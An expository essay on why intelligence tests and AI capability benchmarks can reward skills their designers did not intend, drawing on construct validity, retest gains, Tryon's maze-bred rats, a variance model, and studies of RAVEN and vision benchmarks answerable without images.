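# Why intelligence tests and capability benchmarks can reward skills their designers did not intend

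## What an intelligence test is meant to show

An intelligence test is a set of sample problems, and psychologists treat a person's score on it as evidence of a wider mental ability. AI researchers use benchmarks in much the same way. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand multiple-choice exam questions with one mark for each right answer. Developers compare AI systems by their scores. The sample problems have little value in themselves, so people care about the score as evidence of how well the person or system would do on other tasks, including ones that nobody has set yet.

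The same test score can be good evidence of general ability in one test-taker and poor evidence of it in another. Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices is a puzzle test that researchers often use in place of a full intelligence test. *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures* (2025) describes each puzzle as a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing. The test-taker works out the rule behind the figures and picks the missing one from eight options. Suppose a woman who has never seen such a puzzle gets 25 right, and so does an AI system whose developers spent months generating similar puzzles, training the system on them and keeping whichever version scored highest. Her score is reasonable evidence that she would cope with other unfamiliar problems, but the system's score may show only that it can solve puzzles of this kind.

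Targeting a test means training, building or choosing a system with that test in mind. An untargeted skill is any ability or habit that raises the score even though the test's designers did not intend to measure it.

### How intelligence tests for people work

Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024) write in *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* that the Wechsler scales have been the most popular IQ tests in the world for more than half a century. The overall IQ on the WAIS-5, the newest edition for adults, combines seven subtests, including a vocabulary test, matrix puzzles, copying a pattern with blocks, and coding numbers into symbols at speed.

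The number of questions someone gets right means little without other people's results to compare it with. The publisher of the WAIS-5 therefore gave the test to 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, chosen to match the US census in age, sex, ethnic group, education and region. Publishers use the results from such a sample to set the norms. They set the average for each age group at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15 points, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. An IQ therefore shows how someone did compared with people of the same age. Someone with an IQ of 130 has outscored roughly 98 percent of them, but this does not mean that person is 30 percent cleverer than someone with an IQ of 100. Norms also go out of date. Americans' scores rose by about three points a decade for most of a century (the Flynn effect), so old norms produce IQs that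 are too high. Winter and colleagues put the recent rise at only 1.2 points a decade.

The case for treating performance on such tasks as evidence of general ability goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others, however different the tests look. John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies and found the same pattern in all of them, as Deary, Cox and Hill recount in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (2021). Psychologists summarise the pattern as a general factor, g, a statistical quantity that accounts for about 40 percent of the differences between people across a varied set of tests. The statistical finding is well established, but nobody knows what causes it. Deary and colleagues add that a person may also do well because they are good at that type of test, have the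 specific skills it uses, or are having a good day.

Scores also predict performance at school and work. Children's scores at age 11 correlate with their national exam results at 16, in some studies as strongly as 0.8, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Adults' scores correlate moderately with how well they learn and do their jobs. Psychologists also distinguish crystallised intelligence, which draws on learned material such as vocabulary, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on prior knowledge of them. Matrix puzzles are used to test fluid intelligence, which is why prior practice on them matters so much.

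### From a score to an ability

Psychologists use the term "construct" for the ability a test is designed to measure, such as reasoning. A test has construct validity to the degree that evidence supports treating its scores as a measure of that ability. A reasoning test written in prose so difficult that only strong readers can pass it has little construct validity, because a low score may reflect poor reading rather than poor reasoning.

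*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the classic account of how to establish what a test measures, using an imaginary case. Students' scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, but it might equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failing. The scores also correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which supports the anxiety interpretation. They hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition. More results like these would increase confidence in the anxiety interpretation, and a run of contrary results would overturn it. Cronbach and Meehl therefore wanted researchers to estimate how valid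 a test is, and warned against simply declaring it valid.

Decades before anyone trained a language model, scores on one test of interpreting data depended partly on a skill the test was not meant to measure. The scores reflected students' reasoning, but also, strongly, a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question.

Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people". Intelligence test norms, the correlations behind g (the general factor of intelligence), and the links between test scores and performance in exams and jobs are also based on data from people.

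### Why the step may fail for a machine

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged AI researchers to give their systems IQ tests, and doubted that anyone would soon do so. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) replied in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that someone already had. In 2003 a program of about 960 lines, written by an undergraduate as a quarter of a semester's work, had scored above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests. It handled two kinds of question. It completed words by adding letters at the start or end, using a stored list of 25,143 words, and it filled gaps in series such as 3, 5, 9, 17, 33 by trying a stock of standard patterns. On every other kind of question it was credited with the score of a random guess. The program passed tests it had not seen before, so it had not memorised the answers, but its high scores came from a narrow skill that earned many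 points on those tests.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo trace the problem to the lack of a natural population of machines to sample. Psychologists measure how hard a question is by the share of people who fail it, but a programmer can write a machine that fails the easy questions and solves the hard ones. A test's g loading, meaning how strongly it correlates with g, also depends on a population. Loadings measured in people don't reliably predict which tasks machines will master first. Machines can do arithmetic, which has a low loading, but a small program could also complete series, which has a high one. In 2012, most computers still couldn't read distorted letters, which people do almost without thinking.

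Machines may still have a general factor of their own, a possibility the two authors leave open. They proposed deriving a question's difficulty from mathematics, for example from the length of the shortest program that generates a series. This makes it clear what a question demands, but a special-purpose program can still do well. Hernández-Orallo had already built a test on this principle, and the 960-line program scored slightly better than humans on it.

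The program was not unusual. *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2017) surveyed about thirty programs for taking intelligence tests, going back to the 1960s. Very few could take more than one kind of test, and many contained part or most of the solution because their programmers had put it there.

Today's language models differ from those programs in one important way: they learn from enormous amounts of text, and nobody writes them for a single test. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper against giving AI systems human tests, argue that the gap remains. They compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but the robot has no pulse. Their formal version of the point starts from the usual model of a test question,

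X = α + λξ + ε

where X is the score on the question, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the trait, α is a constant for that question, λ is how strongly the answer depends on the trait, and ε is noise. Publishers estimate α and λ from people's answers. To compare a person with a model, one needs what statisticians call measurement invariance: a person and a model with the same ξ must have the same chance of each possible answer. If λ is large for people but close to zero for models, a model can collect high marks while having very little of the trait. Researchers can check for this, and until they do, the human meaning of the score does not carry over. The argument puts the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. It does not show that language models lack intelligence.

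### The same gap in AI benchmarks

Benchmarks built for AI avoid the borrowed norms but still need construct validity. *Position* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which argues for publishing benchmark results question by question, uses the example of MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions on which average scores have kept rising. It argues that nobody can tell from the averages alone whether the models have become more capable or something else has raised the scores.

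One possible cause is contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a system's training data. This happens, for instance, when a developer trains a model on text that includes a web page listing a benchmark's questions and answers. The usual defence is a held-out set of test tasks, which the organisers keep from developers so that systems first encounter them during the test. The Animal-AI Olympics, a contest for artificial agents, used unseen tasks for this reason.

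Even a new question may have a shortcut that leads to the right answer without the reasoning the designers intended. An image classifier, for example, can tell a cat from an elephant by skin texture rather than shape. Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which determines what input the model receives, what information it retains and which tools it can use. The same model may score differently with a harness that supplies only the text of a question than with one that adds a calculator and notes from earlier attempts.

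### Skills already held, or the ability to gain new ones

How much it matters that tests reward unintended skills depends on how intelligence is defined. One view is that intelligence is a collection of skills. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, defined the field in 1968 as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. On this view, a machine that passes enough tests counts as intelligent.

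Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that skill at a task is evidence of general intelligence in people, but not necessarily in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used general abilities to learn it. A machine may not need those abilities, because its makers can supply the skill through built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a program could store a vast number of situations from a video game, with a good move for each, and respond to any new situation by looking up the nearest stored one. With enough data it would play superbly, but it would have gained nothing of use in any other game.

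Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", after allowing for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how far the new situations differ from the old. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks that neither knew in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. The tasks must also be new to the developers, since a developer who knows them can work out the solution and build it into the system. Human testing has always relied on a similar assumption, that people do not practise for intelligence tests.

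Chollet does not present this as the one true definition, and he grants that skill is the right thing to measure when only the task itself matters, as with a program meant only to play chess. Measuring learning efficiency still requires choosing some tasks and inferring the ability from performance on them. Chollet chose a set of visual puzzles, ARC, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle.

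### What preparation can leave behind

Scores on intelligence tests improve with practice. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025), people who retake an identical test gain about 0.4 standard deviations on average, or six IQ points, and those who take an alternate version gain a little over half as much. When the new questions differ only on the surface, the gain is often almost as large as on the identical test. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (2018) lists three possible causes: a real rise in ability, less interference from irrelevant factors, or skills and strategies specific to the test.

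A system that developers have prepared for a test may have learned a trick that is useful only on that test, a real skill other than the one the test is named for, or a general ability that nobody planned.

People can raise their scores on an intelligence test by learning something close to a pure test trick. *Do We Really Become Smarter When Our Fluid-Intelligence Test Scores Improve?* (Hayes, Petrov and Sederberg, 2015) tracked the eye movements of 35 people who took Raven's matrices twice. Changes in how they scanned the puzzles explained a third of the variation in their gains, and once the researchers removed that part, the remaining gains were no longer statistically significant. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest real gain, but it provides no evidence that they became better reasoners.

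Nicholson, in *Test Prep Doesn't Help Raise Intelligence Scores*, reports on a study of almost 1,400 American eighth-graders. Preparing for standardised school tests added to what the pupils knew but did not improve their fluid intelligence. The knowledge was worth having, but anyone who took the higher marks as a sign of better abstract reasoning would have been wrong.

The human mind is the obvious example of an unplanned general ability. Chollet notes that it evolved to handle particular problems in particular environments, yet people play the piano and solve problems in linear algebra. This shows that general ability can arise unplanned, but not that a benchmark will produce it. On Chollet's account, evolution selected for adaptability itself, and our ancestors' environments did not present a fixed list of questions as a benchmark does.

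Preparing for a test can produce a trick, a different skill or a general ability, and all three can lead to exactly the same score. Telling them apart requires other evidence. For coached pupils, Cronbach and Meehl recall the simple rule of checking whether their schoolwork improves or only their test results. Improvement on tasks that differ from those practised is called transfer. When a system scores well on a test its developers had in view, we need to know how its preparation led to one of these three outcomes and how much the score proves given that preparation.

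## Why selecting on a score favours everything that raises it

In 2013 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong used a school inspection to explain why preparation matters so much. An inspector has to judge the all-round education of a class of 14-year-olds. The pupils talk intelligently about the factions of the French Revolution, answer quickly on the properties of prime numbers, and can all play pieces from Mozart's *The Magic Flute* passably. The inspector is ready to approve the school, but learns that the principal knew which questions to expect, because the inspector rarely changes them. For three years the pupils have studied nothing but eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart operas. They have learned something, but the inspector can no longer tell how good the rest of their education is, because these three topics are no longer a fair sample of it.

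Armstrong made the same argument about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in a written conversation. If engineers built a machine to track rats across a city and it also passed the test, Armstrong would conclude that it was very probably intelligent. It could hardly talk well without some ability that goes far beyond tracking rats. He would conclude much less if a program written to pass as human produced exactly the same conversation, because its developers kept whatever made it more convincing and it may be good at nothing else. Passing is therefore stronger evidence of intelligence when a system was optimised for something else. Armstrong thought a machine built for the test would still be impressive if it passed, and more so if the conversation was long and complicated.

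Social scientists noticed the problem long before. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, is that the more people rely on a number to make decisions, the more others will corrupt both the number and the process it was supposed to monitor. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The pupils in Armstrong's example did not cheat, although both laws bring cheating to mind. A score can lose most of its value as evidence even when everyone is honest, and some simple statistics show by how much.

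### How much of a high score is general ability

Write a system's score, counted from the average, as

X = G + S + E

where G is general ability, S is skill that helps only on this test, and E is luck on the day. Suppose that the three are independent and that each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around zero. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures how much each one differs between systems. Let it be 100 for G, 25 for S and 25 for E. Independent variances add up, so the variance of the score is 150. The best estimate of G is then the score multiplied by G's share of the variance:

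estimated G = X × 100 / (100 + 25 + 25)

A system that scores 30 points above average probably has a G about 20 points above average. Skill at the test and luck account for about 5 points each.

Now suppose that developers start to target the test. Some train hard on similar questions, some find a good trick and others do nothing, so the variance of S rises to 400 and the total variance to 525. The same score of 30 now implies a G only 5.7 points above average (30 × 100/525) and an S of 22.9. The systems are as able as before, but a high S is now another likely explanation for a high score.

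Independence is a strong assumption, because able systems may also learn the trick faster. If G and S correlate at 0.5, their covariance is 100 (0.5 times the two standard deviations, 10 and 20). This raises the variance of the score to 725, and the estimate of G becomes 30 × 200/725, or about 8.3. The correlation could also be negative, for instance if time spent on the trick reduces the time spent on general ability. At −0.5, with these variances, a score contains no information about G.

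| Test-specific skill (S) | Estimated G at a score of 30 | Estimated S | Correlation of score with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance 25, independent of G | 20.0 | 5.0 | 0.82 |
| Variance 400, independent of G | 5.7 | 22.9 | 0.44 |
| Variance 400, correlated 0.5 with G | 8.3 | 20.7 | 0.74 |
| Variance 400, correlated −0.5 with G | 0.0 | 27.7 | 0.00 |

With a positive correlation, the score still ranks systems fairly well by general ability but greatly exaggerates the gaps between them, so the leader on a leaderboard could look far more capable than it is.

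A score of 30 also becomes less rare once scores spread out. In the first case about one system in 140 scores that high, but after independent targeting about one in ten does. A targeted system as rare as one in 140 would score 56, and its estimated G would be 10.7. With a correlation of 0.5, the estimated G for a system that rare would be 18.2, close to the original 20. Picking the top scorer therefore still tends to select an able system, although its score will overstate its ability.

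The model also keeps the average of S at zero, which can make the estimate of G too high. If targeting instead gives every system an extra 20 points and leaves the original variances unchanged, a system 30 points above the old average is only 10 points above the new one, and its estimated G is 6.7. The normal curves make the estimate of G rise steadily with the score, and this assumption matters most for the highest scores. If a few systems have found a trick that earns full marks, a perfect score may be weaker evidence of general ability than a good one.

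Repeating the test does not reveal the problem. Psychologists call a test reliable if people who take it twice get similar results. In the model, targeting makes the test look more reliable, because skill at the test carries over to the second sitting. If S and G are independent, the correlation between two sittings rises from 0.83 to 0.95, while the score's correlation with G falls from 0.82 to 0.44. Averaging scores over many sittings removes the luck but not the effect of S.

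### Rats bred to run a maze

Breeding experiments come close to testing this argument directly. A breeder can choose parents by one score for many generations and then examine what else has changed in their descendants.

McClearn's history of the field, *The Inheritance of Behavior* (1962), describes a first attempt to breed rats for maze performance, by the psychologist Edward Tolman in 1924. Tolman ran 82 rats through a maze, then mated the best performers with each other and the worst with each other. Their offspring differed as he had hoped, but the gap shrank in the next generation. Inbreeding may have weakened the better line. The maze was also not a very reliable test, so some of the "bright" parents had probably just been lucky, and their offspring would not have inherited that luck.

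Tolman's colleague Robert Tryon started again with a maze that recorded errors automatically. Tryon (1942), in *Individual Differences*, reports that he gave 142 rats 19 trials each in a maze with 17 blind alleys and counted how often each rat entered one. The counts had a reliability of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. He then bred a "maze-bright" line from rats that made few errors and a "maze-dull" line from rats that made many. By the seventh generation, the worst of the bright rats did about as well as the best of the dull ones. Further breeding did not widen the gap between the lines.

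In 1963 the psychologists Rosenthal and Fode raised a doubt about experiments like Tryon's. They randomly labelled ordinary rats as maze-bright or maze-dull and told students the labels were real. The supposedly bright rats did slightly better, which suggested that a handler's expectations could produce such results. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an online history of the work, gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the difference between Tryon's bright and dull lines. The differences in the 1963 study were far smaller than Tryon's and barely statistically significant, and no human handled Tryon's rats during the test.

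The breeding worked, but it is less clear what ability Tryon had bred. It was more than knowledge of one maze, because when he ran 141 unselected rats through a second maze with 20 blind alleys, their errors in the two mazes correlated at 0.77. But in other researchers' experiments, maze errors did not correlate with how quickly rats escaped from a box by working treadles, or with how well they learned to choose between a lit and a dark passage. Tryon concluded that "there is no such fact as general learning ability" in rats, only many separate learning abilities.

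Those zero correlations cover only a few tasks, so they are weak support for such a broad claim. Much of the evidence also came from inbred rats, and a real correlation can be hard to detect among animals that are too similar. But inbreeding probably doesn't fully explain the zero correlations, because one large group of inbred rats still showed correlations of 0.56 to 0.66 between different mazes.

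It is also uncertain how the rats solved the maze. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, point out that a rat could memorise a sequence of left and right turns, or perhaps follow the scent of earlier rats. Tryon had tested explanations like these. After 76 rats had learned the maze, he turned off the lights, covered the maze with a blanket to disrupt sounds, swapped sections around and cut out part of the route. The rats ranked in much the same order as before. Their errors before and after the changes correlated at 0.78 over three trials, and at 0.95 on the last trial. Tryon therefore thought that good performers had a better sense of direction and distance within the maze. His explanation is convincing for rats that already knew the maze, but scent or memorised turns may still have helped them learn it.

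Tolman later used rats from the two lines in an experiment on shortcuts. He and his colleagues blocked the rats' familiar route to food and offered 18 new paths, one of which led almost straight to where the food used to be. Of the 53 rats whose choices they counted, 19 took that path. Duvelle and Grieves note that dull rats took the shortcut about as often as bright ones. If taking the shortcut measured a wider understanding of space, selection for maze-running had not improved that understanding. But the result deserves little weight, because rats took the shortcut more often than chance in very few later versions of the experiment.

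In 1949, L. V. Searle looked for a more basic difference between the lines by giving both of them tests of learning, activity and fear. According to McClearn, the bright rats learned faster when they were hungry and working for food, the reward in Tryon's maze, but the dull rats learned faster when they had to escape from water. The bright rats were more active in the maze but less active in running wheels. They were more fearful in open spaces, while some of the maze's mechanical parts frightened the dull rats. Searle's results suggest that part of the bright line's advantage in Tryon's maze came from how it responded to food and to the apparatus. A breeder who had tested the rats only in a food-rewarded maze would have concluded that the bright line was cleverer.

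Some differences between the lines may not have helped the bright rats, because a trait can become common by chance in a small breeding population. The psychologist David Krech and his colleagues found that descendants of the bright rats had higher activity of cholinesterase, an enzyme that breaks down a chemical messenger between nerve cells, and this seemed to be a cause of their success. The researchers then crossed the two lines and mated the offspring with each other, which reshuffles the genes and separates traits that are together only by chance. In the next generation, rats with more enzyme activity made more errors. The team also bred new rats for high enzyme activity alone, and these generally did worse than rats bred for low activity. They came to suspect that the balance between the enzyme and the messenger mattered more than the enzyme by itself.

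W. T. Heron bred his own bright and dull lines of rats using a different maze. McClearn recounts that the dull rats learned only to stop entering the same wrong alley twice, and never learned which alley was correct. This still reduced their errors with practice, so an experimenter who looked only at the total could have thought they were learning the route.

### Coaching and retesting in people

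People gain about six points when they retake an identical IQ test. In the model above, that gain could come from a rise in G, in S, or in both. Researchers can investigate this because IQ tests consist of subtests with different g loadings (correlations with the general factor).

The psychologist Arthur Jensen popularised the method. A researcher lists each subtest's g loading and how much people gained on it, then correlates the two lists. If practice raises general ability, the largest gains should be on the subtests with the highest loadings. If practice mostly teaches people how to do particular subtests, there is no reason to expect that pattern.

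In *Score gains on g-loaded tests: No g*, te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier (2007) concluded that these gains were not gains in g. Armstrong and Woodley (2014) (a different Armstrong) cite their work as evidence that retest gains are significantly larger on the subtests with the lowest g loadings. This agrees with the eye-tracking study of Raven's matrices, which found no clear gain in reasoning.

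The method can miss a rise in general ability, as an invented example shows. Four subtests have g loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. Practice raises everyone's general ability by a tenth of a standard deviation, which adds 0.08, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04 to the four scores. People also learn skills specific to each subtest, which add another 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.50. The total gains are 0.18, 0.27, 0.45 and 0.54, and their correlation with the g loadings is exactly −1. Someone who saw only that correlation might conclude that general ability had not changed, although it rose in every person. The correlation shows only which subtests gained most. To find out whether g itself changed, researchers have to estimate it separately before and after practice, and check that the subtests still measure it in the same way.

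A negative correlation between score gains and g loadings can also arise when people haven't learned a test trick. Armstrong and Woodley report the same pattern in the IQ gains of adopted children, although adoption doesn't prepare children for a test. A better home may well teach a child useful things that contribute little to g. Low g loadings therefore suggest that a gain is narrow, but it can still be valuable.

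Studies that use a single test cannot do this analysis, because a higher score could come from G or from S and there is no other score to compare it with. The forum post *What does it take to show IQ gains?* makes this criticism of most research on n-back training, a memory exercise in which people report whether an item matches the one they saw a set number of steps earlier. Many of these studies measured the benefit with Raven's matrices alone or with only part of an IQ battery.

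### Whether a broader test solves the problem

In the model, a high score is better evidence of general ability when the test covers many different tasks, though only up to a point. Suppose a test has ten parts, each with its own independent S of variance 400 and its own luck of variance 25. Averaging the parts cuts the combined variance of S and luck from 425 to 42.5. An average of 30 then implies a G of about 21, compared with 5.7 for a score of 30 on a single part. With a hundred parts, the figure is nearly 29.

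This works only if the skills are independent. Suppose half the variance of S comes from something that helps on every part, such as familiarity with the question format. Adding parts does not average that out. With ten parts, a score of 30 implies a G of only 9.3, and the estimate never goes above 10, however many parts are added. The students who habitually answered "probably true" would have kept their advantage on a longer test with the same kind of questions.

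Tryon's rats show how easily a test can look broader than it is. Selecting on his second maze as well would have doubled the number of tasks, but rats that did well in one maze tended to do well in the other, so he would probably have bred much the same skill. The treadle box and the lit passage would have been more useful additions. Even a varied set of tasks could favour rats that work hard for food if food were always the reward. To remove that advantage, an experimenter would have to vary the reward as well, as Searle did.

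Defenders of broad tests are right that a skill which helps on every part, and also on tasks outside the test, is no longer a trick. Such a skill belongs in G. But a high score alone isn't enough evidence that a skill works outside the test. Developers who know the hundred tasks can prepare their system for all of them, and it may still fail on a new one.

Stuart Armstrong's remedy was to vary the tests, keep them secret and change the conditions without warning. He suggested asking a chatbot to do calculus and a calculus program to compose music. Critics objected that this demands too much, since most people cannot compose music and many cannot do calculus. Armstrong later required only that a machine not be extremely stupid at anything most people can do at a basic level. By that standard, one failure proves little, but a system that talks brilliantly and fails at almost every other ordinary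 task has probably learned mainly how to talk.

In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that there are hard limits to what researchers can infer about intelligence from behaviour, and that they should study the mechanisms that produce it. In the model's terms, they would try to observe G and S directly instead of estimating them from their sum. Tryon attempted something similar when he turned off the lights and rearranged the maze, but he still could not say exactly what his bright rats were better at.

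## Questions and marking rules that reward something other than reasoning

Tryon could not say exactly what his bright rats were better at. The program that passed IQ tests in 2003 is easier to understand because Sanghi and Dowe, who created it, wrote down its rules. In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, they began by reading published tests and listing the types of question that recurred. They found nine, including number series, unfinished words, directions, comparisons, codes and pictures. Once a program has identified a question's type, it may need only a fixed rule for that type.

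Suppose the question is "What is the next number in the sequence 7 10 13 16?" The program first searches the text for keywords. If it finds "insert", "what" or "which" along with "number", "digit", "sequence" or "series", it treats the question as a series to continue. It then checks that the series contains digits rather than letters, and tries its stock of patterns. One is the arithmetic progression, in which each number exceeds the previous one by the same amount. Here that amount is 3, so the program adds 3 to 16 and answers 19.

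The program can do all this without understanding the sentence. A person would find "Continue: 7 10 13 16" just as easy, but it contains none of the keywords. Sanghi and Dowe acknowledge that a small change of format would defeat the version they tested. They also retyped most of the questions by hand. For example, one puzzle, printed as "wi..nt", asks for two letters that end one word and begin another, such as "re" for "wire" and "rent". The program could handle it only as "2-wi-nt", so a person had already done some of the reading that an IQ test normally leaves to the test-taker.

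The program took twelve tests and scored between 59 and 112.5, with an average of 96.27, close to the human average of 100. It averaged 105.5 on the eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck and 77.8 on the four from websites. A different mix of tests would have produced a different "IQ", and the websites' norms may not be reliable. Sanghi and Dowe attributed the spread to the tests' content, since the program did well on mathematics and logic and badly on general knowledge and language.

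Some of the system's marks were credit for random guessing on questions it could not read. It received 1/n of a mark for each such question with n options, so ten questions with five options each would add two marks. The credit is fair because people can guess too, but those marks are not evidence of any ability.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call this kind of design the "big switch approach", in which a small program identifies the type of problem and passes it to a specialised routine. Adding a new type of question to the test helps only until a programmer adds a routine for it. The researchers recommend replacing fixed lists of questions with software that generates new ones, and ideally new kinds of problem too. But a generator can put the same unintended clue into every question it makes.

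### Clues in the answer options

Sanghi and Dowe's program could not attempt picture puzzles such as Raven's matrices. In a simple matrix, the number of shapes might rise from one to three along each row while the shading darkens down each column. The test-taker has to notice both rules to fill the gap in the grid. Neural networks can learn from pictures, but they usually need far more puzzles than Raven's test contains, so in 2019 researchers released RAVEN, a large set of computer-generated puzzles in the same style.

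RAVEN's generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer, so the right answer has the most in common with the other options. In the table below, the right answer is a large black triangle. The middle column shows options made this way, and the last column shows options made by the method of I-RAVEN, a later correction to RAVEN.

| Option | One attribute changed each time (RAVEN) | Balanced attributes (I-RAVEN) |
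|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Large black triangle | Large black triangle |
| Wrong | Large black square | Large black square |
| Wrong | Large black circle | Large white triangle |
| Wrong | Large black pentagon | Large white square |
| Wrong | Medium black triangle | Small black triangle |
| Wrong | Small black triangle | Small black square |
| Wrong | Large grey triangle | Small white triangle |
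| Wrong | Large white triangle | Small white square |

In the RAVEN column, five of the eight options are triangles, six are large and six are black. Someone who has never seen the grid can find the right answer by choosing the most common shape, size and colour, because only the right answer has all three. In the I-RAVEN column, every shape, size and colour appears exactly four times, so counting doesn't help.

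Some neural networks used the clue to answer most RAVEN puzzles correctly from the options alone, without seeing the grid. Random guessing would get one in eight right. On I-RAVEN, networks that saw only the options scored roughly at chance. At least one model that had outscored people on the original puzzles did far worse on the repaired ones, so its earlier score was poor evidence that it could work out the rules of a grid.

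New puzzles from the same generator would not have exposed the problem, because they would contain the same clue. A held-out set shows whether a system has memorised particular questions, but not whether it has learned how the question writer makes wrong answers. Chollet's ARC puzzles avoid this clue by making the test-taker draw the answer, although they have other shortcuts.

### Image questions answered without the image

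Researchers can check an image benchmark similarly, by asking its questions without the pictures. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) did this in *MMGist* with 23,250 questions from 18 widely used benchmarks. They gave only the text to five models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and collected eight answers per question from each. The models were right 66.7 percent of the time on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2 percent of the time on MMMU, which asks college-level questions about figures in many subjects.

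Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons. The wording or the options may leave only one plausible answer, or the question may ask for a fact that the model already knows, as when a question about a diagram of a cell asks which part produces most of its energy. They removed every question that the five models answered correctly more than half the time on average, with a threshold of 80 percent for yes-or-no questions, which eliminated 40.7 percent of the total.

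Larger models can do this too. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models of the time on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70 to 80 percent of their accuracy, on average, when they received no images. That ratio makes the problem look worse than it is, because it ignores chance. On questions with five options, a model that scored 60 percent with images and 20 percent without them would have "kept" a third of its accuracy by guessing. Comparing each score with chance is more useful. The table does this for two of the models on three benchmarks, using the number of questions each model answered correctly without images. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of MMMU, MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine, and MicroVQA covers microscope images.

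| Benchmark and model | Chance | Without images | With images | With images, filtered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 25% | 48% | 76% | 67% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 45% | 81% | 73% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 20% | 44% | 66% | 41% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 20% | 38% | 78% | 52% |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 20% | 44% | 62% | 15% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 20% | 32% | 69% | 23% |

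GPT-5.1 scored 42 points above chance on MicroVQA with the images and 24 points above chance without them, so more than half of its apparent skill at reading microscope images did not depend on seeing them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 49 points above chance with the images and 12 without them, so the images accounted for most of its success. The MMMU-Pro results are perhaps the most surprising, because the benchmark's designers had already removed questions that text-only models could solve.

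The last column shows scores after Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without its image. Only about a quarter of each benchmark remained. One lucky guess is enough to remove a question, so three models guessing independently among five options would remove 49 percent of the questions. The filter is also more likely to keep questions whose text suggests a wrong answer, which may explain why GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell below chance. Asadi and colleagues say that the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the filtering.

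Their most striking experiment used ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. They trained a small language model that cannot process images on the benchmark's public questions and answers, with the X-rays removed. On a held-out set, it beat all the leading image-reading models they tested, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. The language model was released a year before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the answers beforehand. It had probably learned which diagnoses are common and which cues in the questions point to the right answers. Knowing which diseases are common helps a doctor, but it is not enough to determine whether a particular patient has a collapsed lung.

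The models' explanations do not reveal the problem either. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that did not exist, and the leading models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Benchmark designers often look for flawed questions by asking models to guess, so they may miss some. It is not clear why the instruction matters. Asadi and colleagues think that models draw on hidden patterns in the benchmark when they behave as if an image were present, but the instruction may just make models more cautious.

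Removing the flawed questions does not necessarily change which model comes first. Yuan and colleagues ranked 27 models on their full set of questions and again on the 7,262 that passed all their filters. The two rankings correlated at 0.98, although the average score fell by 20.3 percent. Their filters also removed very easy questions and faulty ones, so the missing images explain only part of the fall. Under the model described earlier, we would expect this result if general ability and test-specific skill tend to rise together. Asadi and colleagues found that the order changed on two of their three benchmarks, but they ranked only three models.

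Deleting the whole picture is a crude test, because a model may use an image without needing much of it. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan and Walter (2026) removed a large part of the image data that several open models received and found that their scores on a popular benchmark barely fell. The models' internal support for the right answer sometimes weakened even when the answer stayed the same, so they were using the image to some extent. A benchmark that counts only right answers cannot detect this weakening.

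The problem also varies greatly by subject. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) covers ten subject areas and reports that adding the image raised accuracy by as little as 1.2 percentage points in one and as much as 77.3 in another. The paper's proposed explanation is that when the text in the training data nearly always suggests the right answer, a model that ignores the picture makes almost as few errors as one that uses it. More training on similar data will therefore not reliably favour the model that uses the picture.

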